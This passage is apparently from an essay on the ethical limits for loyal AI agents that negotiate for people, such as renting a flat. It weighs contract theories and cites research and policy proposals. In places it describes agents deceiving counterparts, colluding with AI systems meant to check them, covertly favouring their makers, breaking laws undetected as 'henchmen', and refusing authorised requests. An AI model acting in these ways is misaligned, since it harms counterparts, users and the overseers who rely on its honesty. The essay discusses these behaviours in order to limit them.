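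He compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for himself at the time. A constrained maximiser cooperates on fair terms with people she expects to cooperate, but treats a straightforward maximiser as he would treat her. Constrained maximisers can make and keep agreements that nobody would offer to a known cheat, but they can also mistake a cheat for one of themselves. Esmaeili (2021) examines this argument in *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained*.

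Suppose people meet in pairs, and a share r of them are constrained maximisers. A person gets 1 for exploiting a cooperator, u″ when both cooperate, u′ when neither does, and 0 for being the victim. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a constrained maximiser fails to recognise a straightforward one who then exploits her. On average, a constrained maximiser gets

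$$u' + rp(u'' - u') - (1 - r)qu',$$

which is the payoff for not cooperating, plus her gain from successful cooperation, minus her loss from being cheated. A straightforward maximiser gets

$$u' + rq(1 - u').$$

The constrained maximiser does better if

$$\frac{p}{q} > \frac{1-u'}{u''-u'} + \frac{(1-r)u'}{r(u''-u')}.$$

With u′ = 1/3, u″ = 2/3 and r = 1/2, the right-hand side is 2 + 1 = 3. So if half the population are constrained maximisers, successful recognition (p) has to be more than three times as likely as being cheated (q). If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, a constrained maximiser gets an average utility of about 0.43 and a straightforward one gets 0.40.

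With these payoffs the threshold is 1 + 1/r, which is about 2.1 if nine people in ten are constrained maximisers and 11 if only one in ten is. So someone who starts keeping agreements in a population of cheats will probably lose by it.

Franssen (1994) objects in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that the argument works only for one person joining a population that follows simple rules and doesn't choose strategically. This is a serious limitation for a theory about rational people, but it matters less for software. When Dana chooses an agent, the other agents already have built-in rules and may not react to her choice. But their owners can react by replacing them, so Franssen's objection applies again when everyone reconsiders their agents.

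### Can software show what it will do?

Delegation also helps with another weakness in Gauthier's argument, which is that people can't easily decide to become trustworthy or prove that they have. A person can instead choose an agent that keeps agreements, and other agents may be able to inspect it.

The philosopher Peter Danielson explored this idea in *Artificial Morality* (1992) by writing small programs that played the Prisoner's Dilemma and could test how an opponent would respond before they chose. He argued that the best of them was a "reciprocal cooperator", which cooperates only when it must to get the other player's cooperation, and exploits anyone who cooperates regardless. An agent like this would keep its agreement with Omar's agent but cheat a trusting Mrs Pell.

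The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz made the idea precise in 2004. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing. In a program equilibrium, neither player could do better by submitting a different program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes Tennenholtz's simplest example, a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. If Dana and Omar both submit this program, they cooperate. If Dana submits anything else, Omar's program defects and she loses the benefit of cooperation.

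This is fragile, since a single extra space in the code would end the cooperation. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a sturdier program, FairBot, that looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. For two FairBots, a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, so the system can prove that they will.

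Consumer agents are not short programs with provable behaviour, so researchers have also asked whether language models can judge one another's strategies. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models to read 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with the programs' descriptive names and comments removed.

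As a rough illustration, suppose agents judged one another equally well. If both had to be right for cooperation to start, p would be about 0.77. If every mistake about a cheat led to exploitation, q would be 0.12. The ratio p/q is then about 6.5, so with Gauthier's example payoffs, an agent would do better by keeping agreements once about 18 per cent of agents did so. Newer models may be more accurate, but these test programs weren't written to mislead a reader.

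Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then let agents running on the model Kimi K2 rewrite their programs after reading an opponent's. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. When they simulated how successful types would spread in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they found two kinds of stable result, one cooperative and one deceptive. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the agents told only to maximise their payoff drove out the other two types. So agents that can read one another's programs can cooperate, but they don't always do so.

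*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaced code with short documents in plain English. One player reads the other's document and decides whether to share a sum of money or keep it all, and a language model works out what each strategy implies. Of nine strategies, the winner shared only with recipients who would share with it. Sharing with everyone came eighth and taking from everyone came last. With a sum of 60, receiving one share made up for giving about five, so a good reputation was worth a lot.

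Two of the strategies treated trusting people in opposite ways. The runner-up took from anyone who shared unconditionally, because such people support cheats. The third-place strategy took from anyone who would exploit an unconditional sharer. Both did well, so it isn't clear whether self-interested agents will prey on someone like Mrs Pell or protect her. The contest Glass described was artificial and had few strategies, and its results could change with different opponents.

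All these games also guarantee that the strategy a player reads is the one its opponent will follow. In real life, Dana's agent could publish a promise to request one viewing and then request two, or a company could change how its agents behave overnight. Someone would have to verify the agent that is actually running without revealing that Dana would pay £1,000. Making everything about the agent readable would show that it keeps agreements, but would also reveal her negotiating position.

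Readable agents can also cooperate against other people. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that get only partial information about their opponents, and found that more information made more cooperation possible. They consider this dangerous because AI systems meant to check one another might collude instead. Readable agents could similarly help two letting companies keep a secret agreement to raise rents. Gauthier's theory explains why each company would keep its word, but it protects the tenants only if the proviso covers them or the companies need their cooperation.

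### Giving delegates safer instructions

Agents may still fail to agree, but the people who send them may be able to limit the damage in advance. In "Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing" (2021), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer asked when people can change their agents' instructions in a way that can't leave anyone worse off, even if nobody knows how the agents will bargain.

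Suppose Dana and her landlord each have an agent in a dispute over a deposit. If neither agent gives way, the case goes to court, which costs each side £300. Dana and the landlord could tell their agents to settle any deadlock by tossing a coin, but to bargain as if deadlock still led to court. The agents would then give way as often as before, and a deadlock would cost much less. If the agents took the lower cost into account, they might give way less often, so the method depends on agents that follow their instructions and can show each other that they do.

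### Agents that imagine the bargain

An agent can't consult everyone each time it acts. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an agent should estimate what the people affected would agree to, and put more effort into this when the stakes justify it. The agent might follow a familiar rule in ordinary cases and imagine a negotiation in unusual ones. Suppose a town bans noise after 10 pm, but every neighbour has come to a New Year's Eve party and is happy for it to continue. An agent that understood the purpose of the ban would see a reason for an exception.

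Levine and colleagues measure the value of an arrangement x by Nash's product, where Δuᵢ is how much person i gains compared with not cooperating. The agent chooses the method m, such as following a rule or imagining a negotiation, that is expected to give the highest value after subtracting the cost C of using it:

$$\max_{m}\; E\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\right].$$

Suppose a simple rule would set Dana's rent at £970. The payoffs would be (3, 2.8), so their product would be 8.4. A simulated negotiation would set the rent at £950, with a product of 10. If we subtract 0.1 for applying the rule and 1 for running the simulation, the simulation scores higher, at 9 to the rule's 8.3. If we subtract 2 for the simulation instead, its score falls to 8 and the rule scores higher.

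When the formula includes third parties, the product is zero if anyone affected gains nothing, however much everyone else gains. If two people each lose 1 while Dana gains 5, the product is −1 × −1 × 5 = 5, which wrongly looks like a good result. The formula therefore works only for arrangements that leave everyone it counts better off, and somebody has to decide whether to count Ruth.

In their main experiment, Levine and colleagues gave four models 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a colleague's protected file when nobody can reach the colleague. Half were easy cases, where following the rule and imagining a negotiation gave the same answer. In the hard cases, breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to follow rules used little computation but did badly on the hard cases. Models that simulated a negotiation were almost always right but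 used the most computation. Models that first chose between the two methods came in between.

The researchers wrote the cases and decided the correct answers themselves, based on the bargain they thought people would reach. The experiment therefore shows that models can follow this kind of reasoning when prompted, but not that real people would accept the results. A loyal agent also has a motive to imagine Mrs Pell as more generous than she is. If it opened her files because a simulated Mrs Pell had agreed, she could fairly object that nobody had asked her.

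Levine and colleagues support a form of bounded loyalty. They want personal agents to be "reasonably steerable", so that users can't direct them to harm others severely or permanently, or to prevent other people's agents from achieving their goals. Taken literally, the last condition is too broad, because Dana's agent prevents Omar's from achieving its goal whenever she gets the flat.

### When bargaining becomes cheap

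Some economists expect agents to make real agreements much more common. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist partly because using a market has costs, such as those of finding prices, negotiating and writing contracts. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that agents could do much of this work very cheaply. Obadia (2026), who wrote ARIA's thesis on agents, thinks AI is already causing these costs to collapse.

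Agents could negotiate over harms that are now too small to be worth the effort. Suppose a delivery vehicle saves £3 by using a street where its fumes cost each of 200 residents a penny. The residents wouldn't meet to negotiate over £2, but their agents could settle the matter in a second. If the residents have a right to clean air, the vehicle's owner pays them between £2 and £3 to use the street. If the owner has a right to use the street, the vehicle still uses it, because the residents would pay at most £2 to stop it. The residents receive money only if they started with the right, so the initial rights still need to be assigned fairly.

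Easier searching could also make hard bargaining matter less. Dana's agent found her an alternative that limits the rent to £960. If Mrs Pell's agent finds her a tenant who will pay £925, the two women have only £35 to bargain over instead of £100. If everyone's agents searched this well, the market for flats would come closer to Gauthier's morally free zone, at least for people who have agents.

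But when agents make tasks easier, everyone can end up worse off, as Dana and Omar did. Shahidi and colleagues point out that applying for a job has become so easy that many firms now report receiving several times as many applications as before. Agents could in principle negotiate a limit on applications, but millions of people would have to join and keep the agreement, which brings back the problem of recognising cheats.

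### People with nothing to offer

Ruth has little to offer the other applicants. Dana and Omar can each gain if the other's agent limits its requests, but Ruth has no agent to restrain. Dana and Omar might agree to take three viewing slots each, which would settle their conflict and leave Ruth with none. Mrs Pell has a reason to deal with Ruth, who could pay the rent, but Dana and Omar don't.

The problem is worse for someone who can't bargain at all, such as a man with severe dementia whom salespeople's agents call every day. The philosopher Norcross argues, in a related criticism, that social contract theories in general fail to explain why we should give more weight to the interests of humans with severe cognitive disabilities than to those of animals with similar or greater abilities.

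Gauthier largely accepts this consequence. In *Morals by Agreement* he says that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. People may still care about them, but on his theory this concern is not part of what rational bargainers owe one another. Many readers take this as a reason to reject the theory.

Defenders have tried to include some of these people through relatives who care about them. The man's daughter, for example, could refuse any agreement that leaves him unprotected. But his protection would then depend on her bargaining power, and a man without a family would get none. This argument also fits badly with Gauthier's view that the terms of the bargain shouldn't rely on people's affection for one another.

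Another reply appeals to self-interest over a whole life. Dana may have dementia one day, so she has reason to agree now to rules that protect people who do. This is a better argument, but it doesn't cover people born with disabilities, because no bargainer risks becoming one of them. To include them, we would have to ask what people would choose if they didn't know whether they were born with a disability, which is Rawls's test.

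Giving everyone an agent would solve only part of the problem, because an agent can speak for someone but can't always give that person something to bargain with. Ines's agent can use a legal right that she already has and didn't have to bargain for with the letting company. Eviction aside, if the company claims £2,000 in unpaid rent, a hearing costs it £300 and she doesn't defend herself, it expects to end up with £1,700. If her agent raises the broken heating and the court cuts the debt to £1,200, the company ends up with £900, so it has reason to accept a much lower settlement. A tenant whose heating works could have the same agent and gain almost nothing from it.

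## Which limits on loyal agents would the tests demand?

Ines's agent can win her a better settlement only because the law already gives her a right to use. Bounded loyalty would give third parties more rights of this kind. The table lists nine possible limits on loyal agents and shows how far each test supports them. "Partly" means a test supports a weaker version of the limit or protects only some of the people who need it. The Rawls column assumes that agents have become part of society's basic structure.

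| Limit | Scanlon | Rawls | Gauthier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deceiving or coercing counterparts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosing that one is an agent, and for whom | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obeying core laws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No covert service to platforms or developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Caps or charges on volume | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Compensation for people harmed | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Responding to emergencies | Yes | Yes | No |
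| A guaranteed agent for everyone | Partly | Yes | No |
| A right to deal with a human or stay out | Yes | Partly | No |

### Deception and threats

Under this limit, an agent may not tell a counterpart anything it has reason to think false, or mislead her with selected truths, on a point that would affect her decision. Nor may it threaten anything worse than ending the talks or using a right that its principal intends to use. Scanlon's test favours Mrs Pell, because a lie takes away her chance to decide on the facts, while the limit takes from Dana only what lies and threats would have won her. Rawls's parties would foresee that publicly permitting lies would reduce trust. Gauthier's proviso rules out the false promise that made Mrs Pell turn away a tenant at £960.

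The main objection is that everyone expects some bluffing in a negotiation, and lawyers' rules allow for it. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct forbid a lawyer to make false statements of material fact to other people, but generally don't require her to volunteer facts to the other side. Under the official commentary, a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement ordinarily don't count as material facts, so a lawyer can usually say that her client won't go above £950 when he would pay £1,000.

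That convention suits lawyers because they all know it, but Mrs Pell may not. A ban on bluffing about limits would do Dana little harm, because her agent can decline to discuss them. It would have to decline every time, because if it answered whenever the truth helped Dana, Mrs Pell would infer from its silence that Dana could pay more. When two agents both know the convention, a bluff about limits misleads nobody, so none of the tests clearly forbids it.

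### Saying who is asking

An agent should make clear at first contact that it is software acting for someone. Before it agrees to anything, it should identify that person and confirm that it has the authority to agree. Mrs Pell needs to know who will owe her the rent. She may also want to choose her words differently with a machine that remembers every figure she mentions. Gauthier's theory gives an especially strong reason for disclosure, since people can't cooperate only with those who keep agreements unless they know who they are dealing with.

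American agency law already protects people who deal with a human agent. *AI Agents and the Law* explains that if an agent hides that he is acting for someone else, the other side can hold him to the deal. The other side can also sue an agent who exceeds his authority and causes it a loss. Suing software achieves nothing, because software has no money. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), adds that AI agents now log in with their users' credentials, so a bank or shop can't tell the agent from the user or refuse requests that go beyond what the user authorised. The brief proposes that agents carry short-lived credentials that prove who the user is, which company controls the agent, and what it may do.

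Naming the principal could harm him. If the agent gives Omar's surname early, a prejudiced landlord might refuse him a viewing. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* proposes that where a person could have acted anonymously, the agent should by default prove that somebody authorised it, without revealing who. A letting site could confirm Omar's income to Mrs Pell and hold back his name until she has chosen whom to invite. The agent shouldn't have to reveal which model it runs on, since that would let companies answer people with expensive agents first.

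A narrower rule in the EU's AI Act requires makers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. The rule doesn't require the system to name its principal.

### One negotiation, fact by fact

Suppose Dana's agent is negotiating the rent on a flat with Mrs Pell, who has no agent. Dana would pay up to £1,000 a month, and her agent may sign for up to £980 without asking her. Her job contract ends in three months, and she has a cat, although the lease bans pets. She smelled gas when she viewed the flat.

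| Fact | If Mrs Pell doesn't ask | If she asks | What the agent may never say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana would pay £1,000 | Say nothing | Decline to discuss limits | That another landlord has offered her £900, if none has |
| The agent is software acting for Dana | Say so at the start | Confirm it | That it is Dana |
| It can't sign above £980 | Say so before agreeing to more | Decline to give the figure | That a deal at £990 is final |
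| Dana's job may end soon | Say nothing | Answer truthfully or openly decline | That her job is permanent |
| Dana has a cat | Say so before she signs | Answer truthfully | That she has no pets |
| The flat smelled of gas | Say so at once | Answer truthfully | That Dana noticed nothing wrong |

The job and the cat differ in what Dana promises. She may sincerely expect to find more work and pay the rent, and Mrs Pell can draw her own conclusions from a refusal to answer. But if Dana signs a lease that bans pets while she owns a cat, she makes a promise she is already breaking. The gas is an emergency, so the agent must mention it even if that delays the deal.

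Mrs Pell might also ask the agent what it thinks a fair rent would be. The Model Rules forbid a lawyer to let an unrepresented person think the lawyer is neutral, and an agent should likewise remind Mrs Pell that it works for Dana. If Mrs Pell mentions her £900 limit anyway, none of these rules stops the agent from using it.

Lawyers owe more candour to a court than to an opponent. When a judge hears only one side, the Model Rules require the lawyer to reveal all the material facts she knows, including unhelpful ones. If agents had the same duty when the other side has no advocate, the letting company would have had to reveal its repair records in Ines's case.

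### Obeying the law when nobody would notice

Unrestricted loyalty assumes that agents obey existing law, but loyalty alone doesn't ensure this. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) call agents "AI henchmen" if they break the law whenever it helps their principal and they expect to get away with it. A henchman would still avoid offences that people could easily detect and trace, so it might look law-abiding for years. O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to design agents that refuse to break the law, even when their principals tell them to.

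Anyone a crime might harm can demand this limit, and nobody can reasonably complain about losing the profits of undetected lawbreaking. Rawls holds that people have a natural duty to support just institutions. Gauthier's test supports laws that stop people from gaining at others' expense. O'Keefe and colleagues explain agency law in the same way, writing in a passage quoted in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) that it prevents principals from "unjustly benefitting by externalizing harms" that their agents cause.

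Requiring agents to obey every law could be absurd, as it would be for the passenger who wants to go slightly over the speed limit to reach hospital. Some laws are also unjust. O'Keefe and colleagues avoid much of this problem by focusing mainly on central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, the law on wrongs such as negligence. They are also open to letting agents take some legal risks. They think the case for requiring obedience is strongest for agents that exercise government power, and they are unsure when to require it of other agents, so their argument only partly covers Dana's flat-hunting agent. The idea is still at the research stage. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe it as a "plausibly desirable" form of the technology.

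Requiring agents to obey the law also protects third parties less than it seems to. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI, and that many laws depend on human concepts such as intent. Suppose Dana's agent invents a rival offer without her knowledge. If fraud requires intent, a court may find that she had none and that software can't have any, so Mrs Pell would have no fraud claim against either. So a separate rule against deception is needed even if every agent obeys the law.

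### No covert service to a platform or developer

Unlike the previous limits, which protect other people from Dana's agent, this one protects Dana herself. The agent may not favour its maker, its operator or their business partners at her expense without her knowledge. All three tests support this limit. Dana would have an obvious complaint about such favouritism, and Rawls's parties would not want to depend on an agent with hidden loyalties. Gauthier's bargainers might accept an openly sponsored agent in exchange for a lower price, but they could not bargain over a term concealed from them.

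Genasci Smith and colleagues would go beyond disclosure, because users rarely see the options that an agent rejected. They want a legal duty of loyalty on developers and deployers, the companies that build agents and offer them to users. The companies would have to:

- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent;
- not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm users' interests;
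- use the data only for the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else;
- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

The duty would begin with regulated areas such as health care and finance. It would need a public enforcer, because a breach is hard to notice and costs each victim little. If an agent steered a million travellers to hotels that cost £3 more, its maker's partners would take an extra £3 million, but hardly any of the travellers would sue.

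Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, a report for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and found that none accepted a duty of loyalty. He suggests that companies that build agents on such models could accept specific duties in their own contracts, and testers could then check whether the agents fulfil them. When he gave a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, a contract of this kind, it met the standard in 33 of 40 consumer scenarios. Some failures were refusals of requests that the user had authorised. Only two of the scenarios tested whether the agent resisted payments from sellers, so the results are weak evidence about hidden loyalty.

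Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* applies loyalty to the organisation that runs an agent as well as to the software. The organisation would have to put consumers first in its own rules and in how it handles their data.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, doubt that dominant platforms will build loyal agents by default. They want users to run and control their own agents, either on their own computers or in an encrypted private cloud. To make this possible, they call for public access to computing power and to AI models that platforms don't own, open technical standards, and market rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors. If each side of a deal had its own representative, a platform in the middle would have less power to rig the deal.

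The best argument against a strict ban on sponsorship is that sponsors can pay for agents that poor people couldn't otherwise afford. Guaranteeing everyone a public agent would largely remove that argument.

Someone who controls her agent completely may be able to remove the limits that protect Ruth. Kapoor and colleagues warn that companies can use built-in restrictions to impose illegitimate rules on users, but Ruth still needs some restrictions. The people and services that receive an agent's requests can enforce some of them. If Mrs Pell's booking page accepts only one request from each verified person, Dana can't get more accepted by changing her software.

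### Caps and charges on volume

A workable cap would allow each person one active request for any scarce thing, such as a viewing, and a fixed number of messages a week to strangers who haven't agreed to receive more. Ruth's complaint about losing 5.6 hours a week supports it, and so does agent users' interest in ending a race that leaves none of them better off. Gauthier's bargainers would accept a cap for the second reason alone, and they might set it too high to help Ruth.

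A charge is more flexible than a cap, but it can also stop people who have good reason to send many messages. If senders paid recipients a penny per message, it would cost Dana £100 to have her agent write to 10,000 strangers, so she would no longer do it to save £40 on a bicycle. But the charge would also stop Ines, whose agent would have to pay £10,000 to write to a million people in search of the letter that could save her home. A cap of 100 messages would stop her too. Either rule needs an exception for emergencies, and a court or council could send those messages itself to prevent senders from abusing the exception.

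Existing American law doesn't treat lost time as the main harm. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* describes two cases. One court ordered a company to stop searching eBay's site with software whose requests made up about 1.5 per cent of the site's daily traffic. Another court rejected Intel's claim against a man who had emailed tens of thousands of its employees, because he hadn't damaged or impaired its servers.

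The paper's own proposal is more helpful to recipients. It would let platforms restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, by the least restrictive means that work, and without doing more harm than good. Server load counts as a harm, and some platforms say that an agent answering one user's question can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. Principals can object that platforms might use server load as an excuse to keep out rivals' agents. Publishing the traffic cap and applying it equally to the platform's own agent would make that harder.

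### Giving way in an emergency

If an agent has good evidence that someone faces serious harm, or would have found it with a quick check, it should pause and tell its principal. If she can prevent the harm with a slight or moderate sacrifice, the agent should stop competing. Scanlon's Rescue Principle supports this limit. Rawls also recognises a natural duty of mutual aid, and thinks it is valuable largely because everyone knows they can rely on others in hard times. Gauthier's test doesn't support the limit, because his proviso forbids making people worse off but doesn't require anyone to help them.

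Principals would probably lose little. Suppose one applicant in a hundred is about to become homeless, and Dana has five rivals for each flat. At least one rival will be in that position in about 5 per cent of contests. If she gives way in those, her chance of getting any one flat falls from 16.7 to 15.9 per cent. She also gets the same protection if she is ever about to lose her own home.

The limit encourages false claims of hardship. A council's housing office could reduce them by issuing a confirmation of hardship, which one agent could pass to another without further details. People who can't get proof in time would still lose out, so the rule might let them claim hardship without it, with a penalty for lying. Neither Genasci Smith and colleagues nor the paper on normative infrastructure proposes such a duty.

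### Compensation

Anyone who suffers a serious loss through someone else's agent should be able to claim from a fund that users pay into, without proving who was at fault. Suppose a million people like Ruth share the one-in-a-million risk of ruin that the ten million users faced in the earlier case. About 11 people will then lose 11 million units in total, which the fund can cover if each user pays in 1.1 units. Users keep 8.9 of their 10 units, compared with an expected 9 without the fund, and Ruth's expected loss falls from 1 unit to nothing. Both Scanlon's contractualists and Rawls's parties have good reason to accept that exchange. Gauthier's users have a selfish reason to insure themselves, but much less reason to cover Ruth.

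Money can't fully make up for some losses, such as a family's home, and a payment shouldn't become a licence to cause harm. The fund should therefore add to the duty to stop rather than replace it, and pay for accidents that a careful agent would not have foreseen. If every agent had the same fault, the claims would exhaust the fund, so it can't substitute for using independent models.

Remedies designed for users can fail to protect strangers. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and propose preventing many of them with software. For example, technical interfaces could limit what an agent can do, and explanations could help a user reverse its mistakes. Reversal would help Dana if her agent bought the wrong flight, but it harmed Mr Hale, who had already spent her deposit in good faith. Genasci Smith and colleagues want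 companies to report to the US Federal Trade Commission any incident in which an agent acts without authority, causes financial damage or seriously departs from its instructions. If companies also reported strangers' losses, a fund could use the reports to find people like Mr Hale.

### An adequate agent for everyone

One limit would require that everyone can get an agent that meets a published standard for dealings over housing, work, health care, benefits and court cases, free if necessary. Without it, a patient who can't afford a lawyer to challenge her insurer would have a complaint. Scanlon's test supports giving her an adequate agent, while Rawls's concern for equal standing as a citizen supports giving her one as good as anyone else's in court and in politics. Gauthier's test supports neither, because an insurer has no selfish reason to pay for an agent that would argue against it.

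Taxpayers might object that the money would do more good as rental assistance, but tenants have to claim that assistance, and agents could help them do so for less than the lawyers in Memphis did. A harder problem is that "adequate" depends on what other people have. A public agent that matches most landlords' agents this year may be far weaker than them next year. The paper on normative infrastructure mentions pairing agents of similar ability as one remedy. That could work where a court or platform runs the meeting, but a letting company would have little reason to agree to it.

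Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, would give every citizen an agent that votes on each proposed law according to the citizen's views. The citizen could step in at any time. Lavi accepts that such a public could be manipulated or swing to extremes, and would therefore protect basic principles with separate procedures. Lavi calls the plan almost paradoxical, because powerful people would have to set it up and then step aside. The agents could differ in quality, or their votes could drift towards the opinions of their underlying model, as happened with Fulay and colleagues' simulated trustees.

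Voting also requires an exception to the disclosure rule. A tenant whose landlord could see how her agent had voted would still have reason to want anonymity, even if, as Lavi suggests, people now care less about it in politics and may not need it once power is widely shared. Her agent should prove that she is entitled to vote but not reveal who she is.

### Dealing with a human, or staying out

Ruth needs a way to find a home without an agent. Organisations that provide housing, work, health care or public services should let people deal with them directly on terms that aren't much worse, and should have a person review any serious decision on request. A letting company could hold back one viewing slot in six until the evening. EU data protection law already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them, but that right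 doesn't help someone who never hears about a flat in time.

Scanlon's test supports the limit because anyone may have good reason not to hand over her messages and medical history. Rawls's test supports it if abstainers are among the worst off or refuse agents on grounds of conscience. It gives much weaker support to a comfortable person who just dislikes agents. Gauthier's bargainers gain nothing from Ruth's access. Under the limit, principals give up a little speed and organisations pay for staff.

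This right depends on the disclosure rule, because agents could otherwise pretend to be people to get the reserved slots. Mrs Pell could reasonably reject a rule that made her personally available to every applicant, so between two private people the right entitles Ruth to have her message considered but not to a conversation.

Mrs Pell may want the opposite protection and refuse to deal with agents at all. The paper on normative infrastructure sets a strong presumption against platforms that block users' agents, but accepts exceptions for spaces that people need to keep human, such as support groups. It also defends Wikipedia's volunteers, who in March 2026 banned an AI agent that had been writing and editing articles. Mrs Pell is a landlord with one flat, not a platform, and her preference seems reasonable. But if she refuses an applicant who can't use a phone or fill in a form without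 an agent, that applicant loses far more than Mrs Pell would by reading one more message.
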